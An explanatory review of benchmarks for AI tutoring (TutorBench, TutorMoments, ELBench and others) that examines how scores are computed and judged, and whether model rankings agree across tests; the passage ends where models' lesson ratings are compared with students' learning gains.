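*EducationQ* (Shi, Liang and Xu, 2025) scored the student's answers rather than the teacher's replies. Fourteen models each taught a simulated student, played by Llama 3.1 70B, using 1,498 difficult multiple-choice questions. The student answered each question, discussed it with the teacher for five rounds, and answered it again. The teacher was told whether the first answer was right but wasn't shown the options, so it couldn't just name the correct letter. Llama 3.1 70B was the best teacher, raising the student's accuracy by 11.01 percentage points from 47.73 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model, raised it by 7.48 points. Shi and colleagues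 conclude that neither a model's size nor its general reasoning ability reliably predicts how well it teaches.

The winner was teaching a copy of itself, so Shi and colleagues checked whether the pairing explained its result. They tried three teachers with three different student models on a subset of 198 questions, and Llama 3.1 70B produced the largest gain with every student. A more serious problem is that the gain measures only help with the question at hand, because the second test repeats the same question with the conversation still in view. If the teacher's questions suggest that the first answer was wrong, the student can switch to another option without having learned anything it could use elsewhere.

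Later benchmarks are designed to cover longer periods. Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models* describes EduClaw-Bench, which follows simulated learners over 30 days. Almost none of the tested combinations of model and agent software tutored well for the whole period.

### Marking a reply against a rubric

Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, in *TutorBench*, moved beyond mathematics. Their 1,490 conversations cover six science and mathematics subjects at high-school level, and 828 include an image, such as a photograph of handwritten work. The model has to re-explain something after a follow-up question, assess a student's solution, or give a hint. Subject experts wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the reply meets each criterion. A criterion carries a weight of 5 or 1, or of −5 if it describes a serious fault:

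score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

In one conversation, a student is working out the mean and standard deviation of the hours that 30 classmates spend studying, and needs a hint. One criterion deducts five points for revealing the answer, 2.74. Another gives one point for clear formatting, and a third gives five points for explaining that the square root of the variance is the standard deviation in the original units. On these three criteria, a clearly formatted reply that explains the square root but reveals the answer gets (5 + 1 − 5) / 6, or 17 percent. A clearly formatted reply that only asks the student to recheck the mean gets the same score, although many tutors would start there and leave the square root for later.

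The rubric favours a full reply over a small first step, which probably hurt the only product in the study designed for teaching. OpenAI's study mode, which tends to work through a problem in short exchanges, scored 46.9 percent, while ordinary GPT-5 scored 55.3 percent. Srinivasa and colleagues say that the benchmark is poorly suited to partial replies, and they leave study mode out of their main ranking. They add that even its complete replies were shorter than GPT-5's and met fewer criteria.

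Srinivasa and colleagues tested 16 models, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.65 percent. Low scores were to be expected, because the researchers had kept only conversations on which at least three of five strong models scored below half. The differences between skills are more informative than the overall scores. On average, models met about 53 percent of the criteria on recognising a student's correct and incorrect steps, but only 33 percent of those on giving examples or analogies.

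Newer models have mostly made little progress. Meta's Muse Spark leads Scale Labs' current *TutorBench* leaderboard with 68.55 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, comes second with 56.62, just one point above Gemini 2.5 Pro from June 2025. The ranking doesn't show whether Muse Spark is a much better tutor or writes fuller replies that satisfy more criteria.

### Why "never give the answer" is a poor rule

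MathTutorBench and TutorBench both reward a tutor for withholding the answer. The rule is attractive because it is easy to check and because chatbots readily give answers that students can copy without thinking. TutorBench applies it where the instructions ask for a hint, which is fair, since a reply that reveals the answer ignores them.

But when the rule is used as a general measure of tutoring, it penalises help that some students need. A student who has never seen long division may need a worked example before a hint makes sense, and one who has been guessing for ten minutes may learn more from seeing one step than from another question.

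The rule also misses much of the help that does harm. A tutor can over-scaffold, or do more of a student's thinking than the student needs, without stating an answer. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, includes a teacher's comments on a session in which a student began a new problem and said they didn't need help. The tutor still used guiding questions to lead the student through every step. The teacher called this over-scaffolding because the student lost the chance to make sense of the problem and the tutor lost the chance to find out what the student understood. A judge who checked only whether the tutor revealed the answer would have passed this tutor, and one who rewarded guiding questions would have given high marks.

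### Replaying a real session

Zhang and colleagues built TutorMoments, the Ai2 benchmark, to test whether a model's help fits the moment. It draws on sessions from an American programme of regular one-to-one online tutoring, almost all of it in mathematics. The tutors were trained volunteers and college students, and they taught children in grades 2 to 7. Sessions averaged 54 minutes and 384 turns.

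Experienced mathematics teachers read 122 of the transcripts and marked 1,536 moments where the tutor chose, or should have chosen, between scaffolding and a push for rigor. For each moment, they described the situation, what the tutor did and how it turned out. They also picked a cut point, a student's turn after which another tutor could take over. On average, 3.5 teachers described each moment. A language model converted their descriptions of the situation into labels, which matched a researcher's labels in 96 percent of 200 checks. By majority vote, 738 moments called for scaffolding and 260 for rigor. Zhang and colleagues used 520 moments: all 260 that called for rigor and a random 260 of the others.

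In a replay, the model under test reads the real transcript up to the cut point and takes over as tutor. It writes three turns, and Claude Opus 4.6, playing the student, writes two in between. Claude is given the rest of the real session to help it keep the real student's misconceptions, but in pilot runs it still learned more easily than a real student would.

Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), which announced the benchmark, illustrates this with a student who has reached 4/4. The tutor asks what it means, and the student only repeats "Four fourths." The transcript stops there. In the real session, the tutor then stated the rule that a number over itself equals one and went through 2/2, 3/3 and 4/4 while the student supplied the answers. In the replay, the model compares the fraction to a pizza cut into four pieces and asks what you have if you have all four. The simulated student suggests, a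 little uncertainly, one whole. The model confirms this and asks about 5/5, and the student again says one whole. The replay ends after the model proposes adding 2/5 and 3/5.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judges the tutoring. It describes what the tutor did in the style of the teachers' notes, breaks the description into separate actions, and uses them to classify whether the tutor scaffolded, pushed for rigor or over-scaffolded. The pizza counts as scaffolding because it presents the same idea in another form. If most of the teachers called for scaffolding, the replay succeeds as long as the judge finds no over-scaffolding. If most called for rigor, the replay fails because the tutor never asked the student why four fourths make one, unless the judge counts the final sum as a harder challenge.

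The score for appropriate scaffolding is the share of the 260 scaffolding moments in which the model scaffolded without over-scaffolding. The score for appropriate rigor is calculated the same way for the other 260 moments. A third score is the share of all 520 moments without over-scaffolding. Scaffolding and pushing for rigor in the same replay does not lower a model's scores.

### What seven models did

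Zhang and colleagues ran each model with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring. In the "evaluation-aware" prompt, they explained the trade-off between scaffolding, over-scaffolding and pushing for rigor. The table gives their results as percentages, with the plain prompt first.

| Tutor | Appropriate scaffolding | Appropriate rigor | Avoids over-scaffolding |
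|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5 → 85.8 | 20.8 → 83.1 | 46.2 → 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 → 83.1 | 8.5 → 79.2 | 43.7 → 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7 → 89.6 | 22.3 → 71.2 | 54.6 → 85.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3 → 88.5 | 15.8 → 64.6 | 59.8 → 81.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 26.9 → 77.3 | 4.6 → 53.1 | 17.3 → 66.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5 → 71.2 | 8.8 → 49.2 | 37.9 → 62.3 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18.1 → 73.8 | 2.3 → 40.4 | 18.8 → 59.8 |
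| Human tutors (no prompt) | 45.8 | 18.2 | 49.6 |

With the plain prompt, GPT 5.5 pushed for rigor appropriately in 12 of the 260 moments that called for it (4.6 percent). When the prompt spelled out the trade-off, the model did so in 138 of them (53.1 percent). It was evidently able to push for rigor appropriately but seldom did so by default.

Over-scaffolding accounts for most of the low first figure, because a push for rigor doesn't count if the same replay also over-scaffolds. GPT 5.5 avoided over-scaffolding in about 90 of the 520 moments, and 70 of those were scaffolding moments it handled well. That leaves at most 20 rigor moments without over-scaffolding. In the other 240 or more rigor moments, it may often have asked for harder thinking too, but the score would not reflect that.

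Guiding questions made up 10 percent of the human tutors' moves and 16 to 23 percent of the models' moves with the plain prompt. With the fuller prompt, most models explained less and asked students to justify their answers about three to five times as often as the human tutors did. They relied heavily on that one move. According to Ai2, human tutors used a wider range of strategies and were much more likely to let the student work alone.

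A model could score well by giving a hint and asking for a reason every time, whatever the student needed, because doing both carries no penalty. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the mix of moves that each tutor used in the two kinds of moment. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two mixes are identical. Claude Sonnet 4.6's divergence rose from about 0.14 with the plain prompt to 0.33 with the fuller one, so it adapted more to the situation. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 0.18, the same as the human tutors', even though its rigor score quadrupled. The fuller prompt seems to have made Opus more demanding in both kinds of moment without making it more selective. These values are rough, because the researchers estimated them from about 100 moments per model and prompt, and Ai2 now warns that the method pulled them all towards zero.

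The human tutors scored lower than the models did with the fuller prompt, but their scores are not an upper limit on how well people can tutor. The teachers picked moments where the tutoring could have gone better, which lowers the original tutors' scores but not the scores of anyone who takes over from them. The human tutors also hadn't been told what the researchers would later count, so the models' scores with the plain prompt are the closer comparison. The human tutors fall within that range on all three scores. A fair test of people against models would give experienced teachers the same cut points and the same instructions.

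Ai2 has since added newer models to its public leaderboard, which ranks models by the average of their scaffolding and rigor scores under the fuller prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 scores highest among the original seven, at 84 percent, but it took more than ten seconds on average to complete a reply, while a person on a video call responds within about a second. Speed matters if a child is to talk with the tutor rather than type, and Ai2 reports that some of the newer models combine high scores with quick replies.

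### Can a model judge tutoring?

All the TutorMoments scores depend on the teachers' labels and on the judge. When several teachers gave a view on the same moment, they all agreed 68 percent of the time on whether it suited scaffolding and 63 percent of the time on whether it suited rigor. Some of the disagreement may come from teachers having different turns of the conversation in mind, and some is ordinary professional disagreement. A model that does what one teacher in three recommended loses the point, just like a model that ignores the student.

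Zhang and colleagues tested the judge by comparing its findings with the teachers' notes on what the human tutors had done. Its F1 score was 0.93 on scaffolding and 0.64 on pushes for rigor. It missed about 45 percent of the pushes the teachers noted. Rigor is hard to pin down even for experienced instructors, and a tutor who pushes by staying silent while a student works leaves little trace in a transcript.

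Those error rates may not apply to the replays, because they were measured on human sessions. If the judge also missed 45 percent of the models' pushes, it could hardly have rated Claude Opus 4.8 as appropriately rigorous in 83 percent of moments. Either it detects the models' pushes more easily, perhaps because they are explicit requests for an explanation, or it counts moves as pushes that teachers would not. Teachers would have to annotate a sample of replays to settle this.

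The judge's findings of over-scaffolding need at least as much scrutiny, because they can cancel a success of either kind. When the judge reported over-scaffolding, at least one teacher had noted it in 72 percent of cases, but two or more had in only 36 percent. The teachers wrote free-form notes and may not have mentioned everything they saw, so the 36 percent figure probably understates the judge's precision. Still, a stricter or more lenient standard for over-scaffolding could change every number in the table.

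The BEA 2025 shared task, an open competition with more than 50 teams, tested how well programs can assess tutors' replies. The organisers, Kochmar and colleagues, collected replies from seven language models and from human tutors to students who had made mistakes in mathematics. Annotators marked whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, gave useful guidance and made clear what the student should do next. They chose "yes", "to some extent" or "no" for each question, and the programs had to predict these marks for 1,547 new replies.

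The main measure was macro F1, which averages the F1 for the three marks so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The best program reached 71.8 percent for identifying the mistake, 59.8 for locating it and 58.3 for guidance. A program that always answered "yes" would have been right about identification 74 percent of the time, but its macro F1 would have been only 28 percent. Much of the difficulty came from the middle mark, "to some extent". When the organisers merged it with "yes", the best score for identification rose to 92 percent. The annotators' agreement was also limited (a kappa of about 0.65), so no program could have matched their marks perfectly.

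Guidance was the hardest quality to judge, and it matters most when choosing a tutor. A program can often find a sentence that points out an error, but judging whether a hint will help requires understanding the student's difficulty.

In a separate track, teams had to identify which of nine tutors wrote each reply, and the best program scored 97 percent. Removing the names therefore doesn't hide the author from a capable judge. This is a concern for TutorMoments because Claude Opus 4.8 judged its own replays as well as other models', and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may prefer their own outputs. Rescoring the replays with another company's model would be a sensible check, though the GPT and Gemini models they tried as judges agreed with teachers less on rigor, with an F1 of about 0.56.

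Narrow criteria make responses easier to judge. On TutorBench, the model judge agreed with human experts on 78 percent of the criteria, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (75 percent). Both figures include some agreement by chance. A judge that errs about this often can still produce a stable average over thousands of criteria if its errors affect all models equally, but a preference for one model's style would not average out.

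GPT 5.5's rise from 4.6 to 53.1 percent on rigor is probably too large to be an artefact of the judge. The four-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same measure is smaller than the sampling margin alone, which is about five points either way with 260 moments.

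## Do models keep the same order from one test to another?

Models' scores can fall from one test to another without their order changing, though people often treat lower scores as evidence of a changed order. Suppose a class takes an easy test in the autumn and a hard one in the spring. If everyone's mark falls by 30 points, the order stays the same, and the autumn marks still predict who will do well in the spring. If the marks fall by only five points but the students change places, the autumn marks predict very little.

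Models' modest results on classroom transcripts and in tutoring replays show that a high exam score is poor evidence of readiness to teach, but the exam could still rank models in the right order. Checking this requires giving the same models both kinds of test and comparing the rankings.

### Six models, two rankings

Vanacore and Kizilcec published both sets of scores for the six models that labelled talk moves in mathematics lessons, but did not correlate them. The correlations below are new calculations from their figures. The table gives each model's CDPK score and its agreement with the expert labels under the shortest and longest prompts, with ranks in brackets.

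| Model | CDPK score | Kappa, definitions only | Kappa, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% (1) | 0.48 (1.5) | 0.54 (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% (2) | 0.38 (6) | 0.57 (2) |
| GPT-5 | 88% (3.5) | 0.47 (3) | 0.49 (5) |
| o3 | 88% (3.5) | 0.46 (4) | 0.45 (6) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 87% (5) | 0.48 (1.5) | 0.58 (1) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82% (6) | 0.40 (5) | 0.52 (4) |

Tied models share the average of the places they occupy, so GPT-5 and o3 both get 3.5 on the exam. The usual short formula for Spearman's correlation is exact only when there are no ties. A version that allows for them is

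ρ = (A + B − D) / (2 × √(A × B))

where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank, and A and B measure how spread out the ranks are in each list. For six models the spread is 17.5, less 0.5 for each tied pair.

With definitions only, the squared differences are 0.25, 16, 0.25, 0.25, 12.25 and 1, which add up to 30. Each list has one tied pair, so A and B are both 17, and ρ is (17 + 17 − 30) / 34, or about 0.12. With all the examples, the squared differences add up to 32.5. The second list has no ties, so B is 17.5, and ρ is (17 + 17.5 − 32.5) / 34.5, or about 0.06.

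Both figures are close to zero, but six models are too few to show whether the exam order and the transcript order are related. By the standard approximation, the 95 percent interval around 0.12 runs from −0.77 to 0.85, so the true relationship could be anything from a near-complete reversal to close agreement. The result also depends heavily on individual models. The correlation rises to 0.53 without Gemini 2.5 Pro and falls to −0.36 without Gemini 3 Pro.

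The transcript ranking also changes with the prompt. The two columns of kappas come from the same models, lessons and expert labels, but they correlate at only 0.20, so no exam could predict both orders well. The correlation is low mainly because Gemini 2.5 Pro moves from last place to second when the prompt includes the examples. Averaging each model's kappa over all four of the study's prompts gives a steadier ranking, which correlates with the exam at 0.32, but the interval is still very wide, from −0.66 to 0.90.

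### Why leading models make a hard test

Marks in a university's entrance exam usually predict students' later grades less well than one might expect, because the university has already turned away everyone with low marks. The students who remain differ little on the exam, so other things decide who does best. Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation in the full group, the correlation in the selected group is

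r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where u is the standard deviation of the exam scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation in the full group. Suppose the exam and the teaching task correlate at 0.8 across all models, and a researcher picks models with only a quarter of the full spread. The correlation falls to 0.8 × 0.25 / √(0.36 + 0.04), or about 0.32.

That is close to what happened here. The standard deviation of exam scores is 3.0 points for the six models and about 10.8 for the 97 models that Lelièvre and colleagues tested. The ratio is 0.28, so a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as roughly 0.35 among the six. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout, which may not hold for language models. Applied in reverse, it turns the observed 0.12 into about 0.4 for the full range, but the interval becomes too wide to be useful, covering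 almost everything from −1 to 1.

A researcher who wants to know whether the exam measures anything related to teaching should treat the drop from 0.8 to 0.32 as a distortion and correct for it. A buyer who has already narrowed the choice to a few leading models should use 0.32, because that is the correlation that applies to their choice. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.8 means that the model with the higher exam score in a pair is also better at the teaching task about 80 percent of the time. At 0.32, the figure is about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

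### Noise in the scores

Chance errors in either test also weaken a correlation, an effect known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.8 between them appears as 0.56.

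Reliability depends on how much the models' scores differ as well as on the test. Sampling error in a CDPK score has a standard deviation of a little over one percentage point, which is small compared with the differences among all 97 models, so the exam's reliability across them is about 0.98. Among the five models in the table that scored between 87 and 91 percent, sampling error could account for about half of the variation, which puts the reliability near 0.5. The 0.5 estimate is rough because it treats the models' errors as independent, even though they all answered the same questions.

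A direct check on another test gave a similar result. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) also scores models on 899 questions, but across academic disciplines. Repeatedly resampling the questions showed that the test could not reliably distinguish models whose scores were less than about two points apart.

Scores on tutoring tests probably vary more between runs than scores on multiple-choice tests, because each of the model's replies changes what the student says next. Buran and Čadek note in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple sampling predicts, especially when a model has to act over many steps.

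Longer tests reduce the noise. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for software that analyses tables of data, includes a proof that the expected agreement between two independent benchmarks of the same kind approaches 1 as both grow. How quickly this happens depends on the most closely matched pair of models, so a test long enough to separate most models may still leave the top two in an arbitrary order. The proof doesn't cover two tests that measure different things. More exam questions would make the exam order more reliable, but that order might still be wrong for tutoring.

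### How many models a fair test needs

The next table shows how the uncertainty shrinks with more models, if the observed correlation is 0.8.

| Number of models | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.65 to 0.89 |

A weaker relationship needs more. Showing that a correlation of 0.32 differs from zero takes nearly 40 models.

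*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of benchmarks covering more than 200 models. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For one pair of chatbot benchmarks, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were compared. Agreement was consistently lower among models with neighbouring ranks than among models drawn at random, and the top three models were almost never the same from one benchmark to another.

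Perlitz and colleagues recommend testing at least ten models, preferably more, chosen at random from a range of sizes, designs and training methods. Judging by the table, ten is a bare minimum. They also advise reporting agreement separately for wide and narrow groups of models, because a single high figure can mislead a reader who only cares about the top models. Finally, they recommend comparing a new benchmark with an average of several established ones. One chatbot benchmark agreed with two similar references at 0.82 and 0.57, so a researcher using only one could have reported either strong or mediocre agreement.

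There may not be 40 leading models to test. In that case, more measurements of each model can help. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) examined pairs of recent, closely ranked models and tried to predict which would do better on a held-back benchmark. Using eight other benchmarks instead of four improved the predictions for six of the nine held-back benchmarks, made no difference for one and made them worse for two.

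### Nine models on *ELBench*

The education studies that give the same models two kinds of test include far fewer models than this. Macina and colleagues compared problem solving with tutoring in eight models, and Lee and colleagues compared knowledge, skills and attitude in seven. *ELBench*, from August 2026, covers nine models.

The benchmark scores models on general capability (knowledge, mathematics and following instructions), safety, practical teaching and educational judgement. For practical teaching, a model explains topics, writes questions, plans lessons across subjects and guides a simulated student through a problem. The top six models scored between 83.1 and 83.7 overall, with no statistically significant difference between them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nominally first overall but came eighth out of nine in practical teaching.

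Scores for general capability and practical teaching correlated at 0.39, and ranks at about 0.53. With nine models, the interval around 0.39 runs from −0.37 to 0.84. Two versions of InnoSpark, a model with extra training for education, lower the correlation. They did badly on general capability, largely because of competition mathematics, but were average at practical teaching. Among the seven general-purpose models, the correlation between scores is 0.69. General capability may therefore be a fair guide to practical teaching among models trained in broadly similar ways, but a poor one for a model with special training.

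*ELBench* breaks down the general capability score for five models, and for three of them the parts do not match the published total. Gemini 3.5 Flash's parts, weighted by the number of questions, come to about 88.5 instead of 93.4. Using the recalculated totals makes little difference here, lowering the correlation from 0.39 to 0.35.

The educational judgement module is the part of the benchmark most like a teachers' exam, because half its items are multiple-choice questions about classroom situations. The correlation between its scores and practical teaching scores is only 0.13, again largely because of one model. GLM-5.1 came third in judgement and last in practical teaching, and without it the correlation is 0.63.

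The most striking correlation is −0.83, between safety and practical teaching. Its interval (−0.96 to −0.37) excludes zero even with only nine models. *ELBench* suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces the kind of openness that scores well in practical teaching. That is plausible, but differences between developers could produce the same pattern. Part of the safety score depends on refusing requests that are sensitive under Chinese norms, such as questions about state governance. The three American models refused only 40 to 50 percent of all the requests that the test counts as ones to refuse, and they came top in practical teaching. Among the other six models, the correlation is about −0.57. *ELBench* did check that no single model was behind the result, but leaving out one model at a time cannot reveal the influence of a group of three.

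All these correlations involve a practical teaching score based on 45 tasks. One task is worth up to 2.2 points, more than the gap between the first- and third-ranked models.

### How a new prompt changes the order

The TutorMoments replays show how much a ranking can change when only the instructions do. Averaging each model's scores for appropriate scaffolding and appropriate rigor, under each of the two prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, gives these two orders:

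| Place | Plain prompt | Fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT 5.5 |
| 6 | GPT 5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 7 | GPT 5.4 mini | GPT 5.4 mini |

The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.68. The two Claude models overtake the two Gemini models, and GPT 5.5 swaps places with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of the changes in rank come from rigor, where the correlation is 0.64. For scaffolding, the correlation is 0.89 and the top four models stay in the same order.

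Neither order is more correct, because the two prompts test different things. The plain prompt mostly shows what a model does by default, while the fuller one also shows how well it follows advice about teaching. A ranking made with detailed instructions is more useful to a company that writes such instructions for its tutor, and the plain-prompt ranking is more useful to a school whose students type their questions straight into a general chatbot. Exam scores give only one order, which can't match both rankings where they differ.

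Changing the test can reorder models too, even within tutoring. Three models appear in both *ELBench* and TutorMoments. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Claude Opus 4.8 at practical teaching on *ELBench* and in the TutorMoments replays with the plain prompt, but lost to it with the fuller prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro came third every time. In language teaching, the best model on *L2-Bench* (2026) also varied by type of task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on most tasks a teacher might set, such as planning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on tasks where the user is a learner who needs conversation at the right level.

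### Evidence that rankings carry over

Some models keep the same order across tests. In TutorMoments, Zhang and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.8 beats the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT 5.5 beats GPT 5.4 mini. This is true of the average of scaffolding and rigor with both prompts. In the transcript study, Claude 4.5 Opus scored higher than Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the exam and under all four prompts, and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam and under three of the four. The order changed between companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Claude 4.5 Opus on the exam, but Opus scored higher on the transcripts under every prompt, though by only 0.01 with the longest. There are too few pairs to be sure, but they suggest that exam scores are a safer guide to choosing between two sizes of one company's model than to choosing between companies.

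Research on general benchmarks gives a stronger reason to expect some agreement. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single underlying quantity, called a factor, can account for most of the differences between them. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, including tests of academic knowledge, coding and paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the main factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The two results are not independent, because both use scores from the same leaderboard, Artificial Analysis. But Zhu also cites an earlier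 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73.

Zhu then tested how well this common factor predicted scores by hiding each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and estimating its scores from the rest. A simple average of a model's other scores explained 77 percent of the variation. A summary with three factors instead of one average explained 81 percent. The extra structure was real but small, and it disappeared with some statistical methods.

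None of these benchmarks measures teaching, but across a wide range of models, the exam order would carry at least some information about tutoring unless tutoring ability were unusually independent of a model's other abilities. If the CDPK partly reflects the common factor, though, any good general benchmark may predict some of the same things about tutoring equally well.

Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, and release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor in Zhu's data. A study that compared models from 2024 with models from 2026 could therefore find a high correlation between an exam and a tutoring test just because scores on both rise with time. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the main factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although with 96 configurations the drop could be due to chance. Buyers usually choose between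 models that are on sale at the same time, so they need to know how well the order holds among models of about the same age.

Outside education, some benchmark rankings do predict results in real use. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company makes a change. Across 12 models, the ranking on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking on real changes. Both rankings had the same top five models and the same bottom three. Leaving out two cases from American banks lowered the correlation to 0.73, which is still high. Ranking the models by price put only 67 percent of pairs in the right order, and ranking them by a popular leaderboard based on users' preferences put 60 percent in the right order.

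In *RehearsalBench*, the benchmark and the real task require the same kind of prediction. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) suggests that this similarity matters. It compared models' benchmark scores with the preferences of people who had used the models in Basque. Scores on Basque benchmarks correlated with those preferences at above 0.80, and most strongly when the questions were originally written in Basque rather than translated. The correlation for English benchmarks was positive but not statistically significant, and Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average. By analogy, translated multiple-choice questions should predict tutoring less well than a test in which the model tutors.

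Researchers could test this in education with existing benchmarks, because the code and data for the Pedagogy Benchmark and TutorMoments are both public. They could run the tutoring replays, with more than one prompt, on 40 models from many companies, chosen to cover the full range of CDPK scores and to include several models from each release period. Giving the same models a general knowledge test would show whether the teachers' exam predicts tutoring better than an exam unrelated to teaching.

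## Do models' judgements of teaching track what students learn?

None of the tests compared so far measures whether real students learned anything. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had sixteen models rate transcripts of American mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with the test-score gains of the same teachers' students. On average, the models gave higher ratings to lessons by teachers whose students gained less. When Hardy and Kim gave more weight to models that did well on a pedagogy benchmark, the mismatch between ratings and gains got worse on at least one task.

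### The lessons and the two rating instruments

The lessons come from the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE), whose researchers spent three years recording fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics in four American school districts. *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (Hardy, 2025), an earlier study of the same data, reports 1,762 lessons by 317 teachers, with more than 10,000 students. Transcripts exist for 1,600 of the lessons. The recordings are over a decade old, according to Stanford HAI's *Language Models in the Classroom*, but researchers have few alternatives. Only one other major study collected lessons, expert ratings and learning gains together, and its data are not public.

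Trained observers scored the videos with two instruments. The Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) has 13 items about mathematics teaching, each scored from 1 to 3 for every seven and a half minutes of a lesson. The Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) has 12 items about teaching in general, such as behaviour management, each scored from 1 to 7 for every 15 minutes. The 63 MQI raters and 19 CLASS raters met every two weeks to keep their standards consistent. At least two people rated each lesson on MQI, but only one rated it on CLASS.

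Giving these scores requires broader judgement than labelling single utterances. One MQI item is the remediation of student errors. Suppose a student adds a half and a third and gets two fifths. A teacher could repair the procedure by reminding the student to find a common denominator, but asking how the total can be smaller than the half they started with deserves a higher score because it comes closer to the misunderstanding.

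Hardy and Kim took their test lessons and prompts from Wang and Demszky's *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?* (2023), an early study in which ChatGPT did poorly at rating lessons. In the new study, each model read a stretch of transcript and rated it on seven items, four from MQI and three from CLASS. Each model did this under three prompts, one with basic instructions, one with an instruction to reason step by step before rating, and one with added detail from the scoring rubric.

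### What value-added measures estimate

A value-added measure is an estimate of a teacher's effect on students' test scores. Statisticians predict each student's end-of-year score from earlier scores and background, then average the differences between actual and predicted scores across the teacher's students. If a class is predicted to average 50 points and averages 53, the teacher's value-added for the year is 3 points, before any further adjustment. The NCTE calculated two versions for each teacher, one from the state's exam and one from its own low-stakes test.

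Hardy and Kim call value-added the gold standard for estimating a teacher's effect on achievement. But *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026), a study of university lecturing, repeats the common criticisms that the method relies on assumptions that rarely hold in practice and that its estimates are unstable from year to year. One assumption is that the adjustments capture every important difference between classes. If a principal gives the most disruptive children to a trusted teacher, and the records don't show how disruptive they are, her estimate falls through no fault of her own. The tests also cover only part of what schools want, so a teacher who gets children to enjoy mathematics might add little to this year's scores.

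The instability is a serious objection to using one year's estimate to set a teacher's pay. It matters less when comparing several hundred classrooms, because random errors partly cancel out, though systematic errors remain.

### Comparing lessons in pairs

A rating of 2 out of 3 and a value-added of 3 points are on different scales, so Hardy and Kim compared only the order of the lessons. Suppose a model gives Ms Reyes's lesson a 3 for remediation and Mr Cole's a 2. If Ms Reyes also has the higher value-added, the two measures agree about this pair. If Mr Cole has the higher value-added, they disagree. If the model gives both lessons the same rating, the pair counts for neither side. Kendall's tau combines all the pairs, with an allowance for ties:

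τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs separated by the ratings × pairs separated by value-added)

If a model rates four lessons 3, 2, 2 and 1, its ratings rank one lesson above the other in five of the six possible pairs and tie in the sixth. If value-added has no ties, and agrees with the ratings on three of those five pairs and disagrees on two, tau is (3 − 2) / √(5 × 6), or about 0.18. Without ties in either measure, a tau of −0.28 would mean that the two measures ordered 36 percent of pairs the same way and the other 64 percent the opposite way.

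Hardy and Kim also corrected for noise in value-added by dividing tau by the square root of the correlation between the two versions. The corrected tau estimates how well the ratings would match a teacher's true effect, so it is further from zero than the observed tau. For example, if the two versions correlated at 0.5, an observed tau of −0.20 would become −0.28.

### What the models rewarded

The models' ratings resembled each other more than they resembled the experts' ratings. A single model's ratings on different items also tended to rise and fall together more than the experts' did, as if it were rating one general impression of good teaching. Some of the gap between models and experts is expected, because human ratings contain a lot of random error, which limits how closely anyone can match them. In *Toward Automated Classroom Observation* (2020), the scores that pairs of trained CLASS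 coders gave the same video correlated at only 0.42 on positive climate and 0.51 on negative climate.

The table shows how each set of ratings related to students' learning. Hardy and Kim checked the experts' ratings against value-added on four of the seven items. The models' figures are averages across all models, after further statistical controls.

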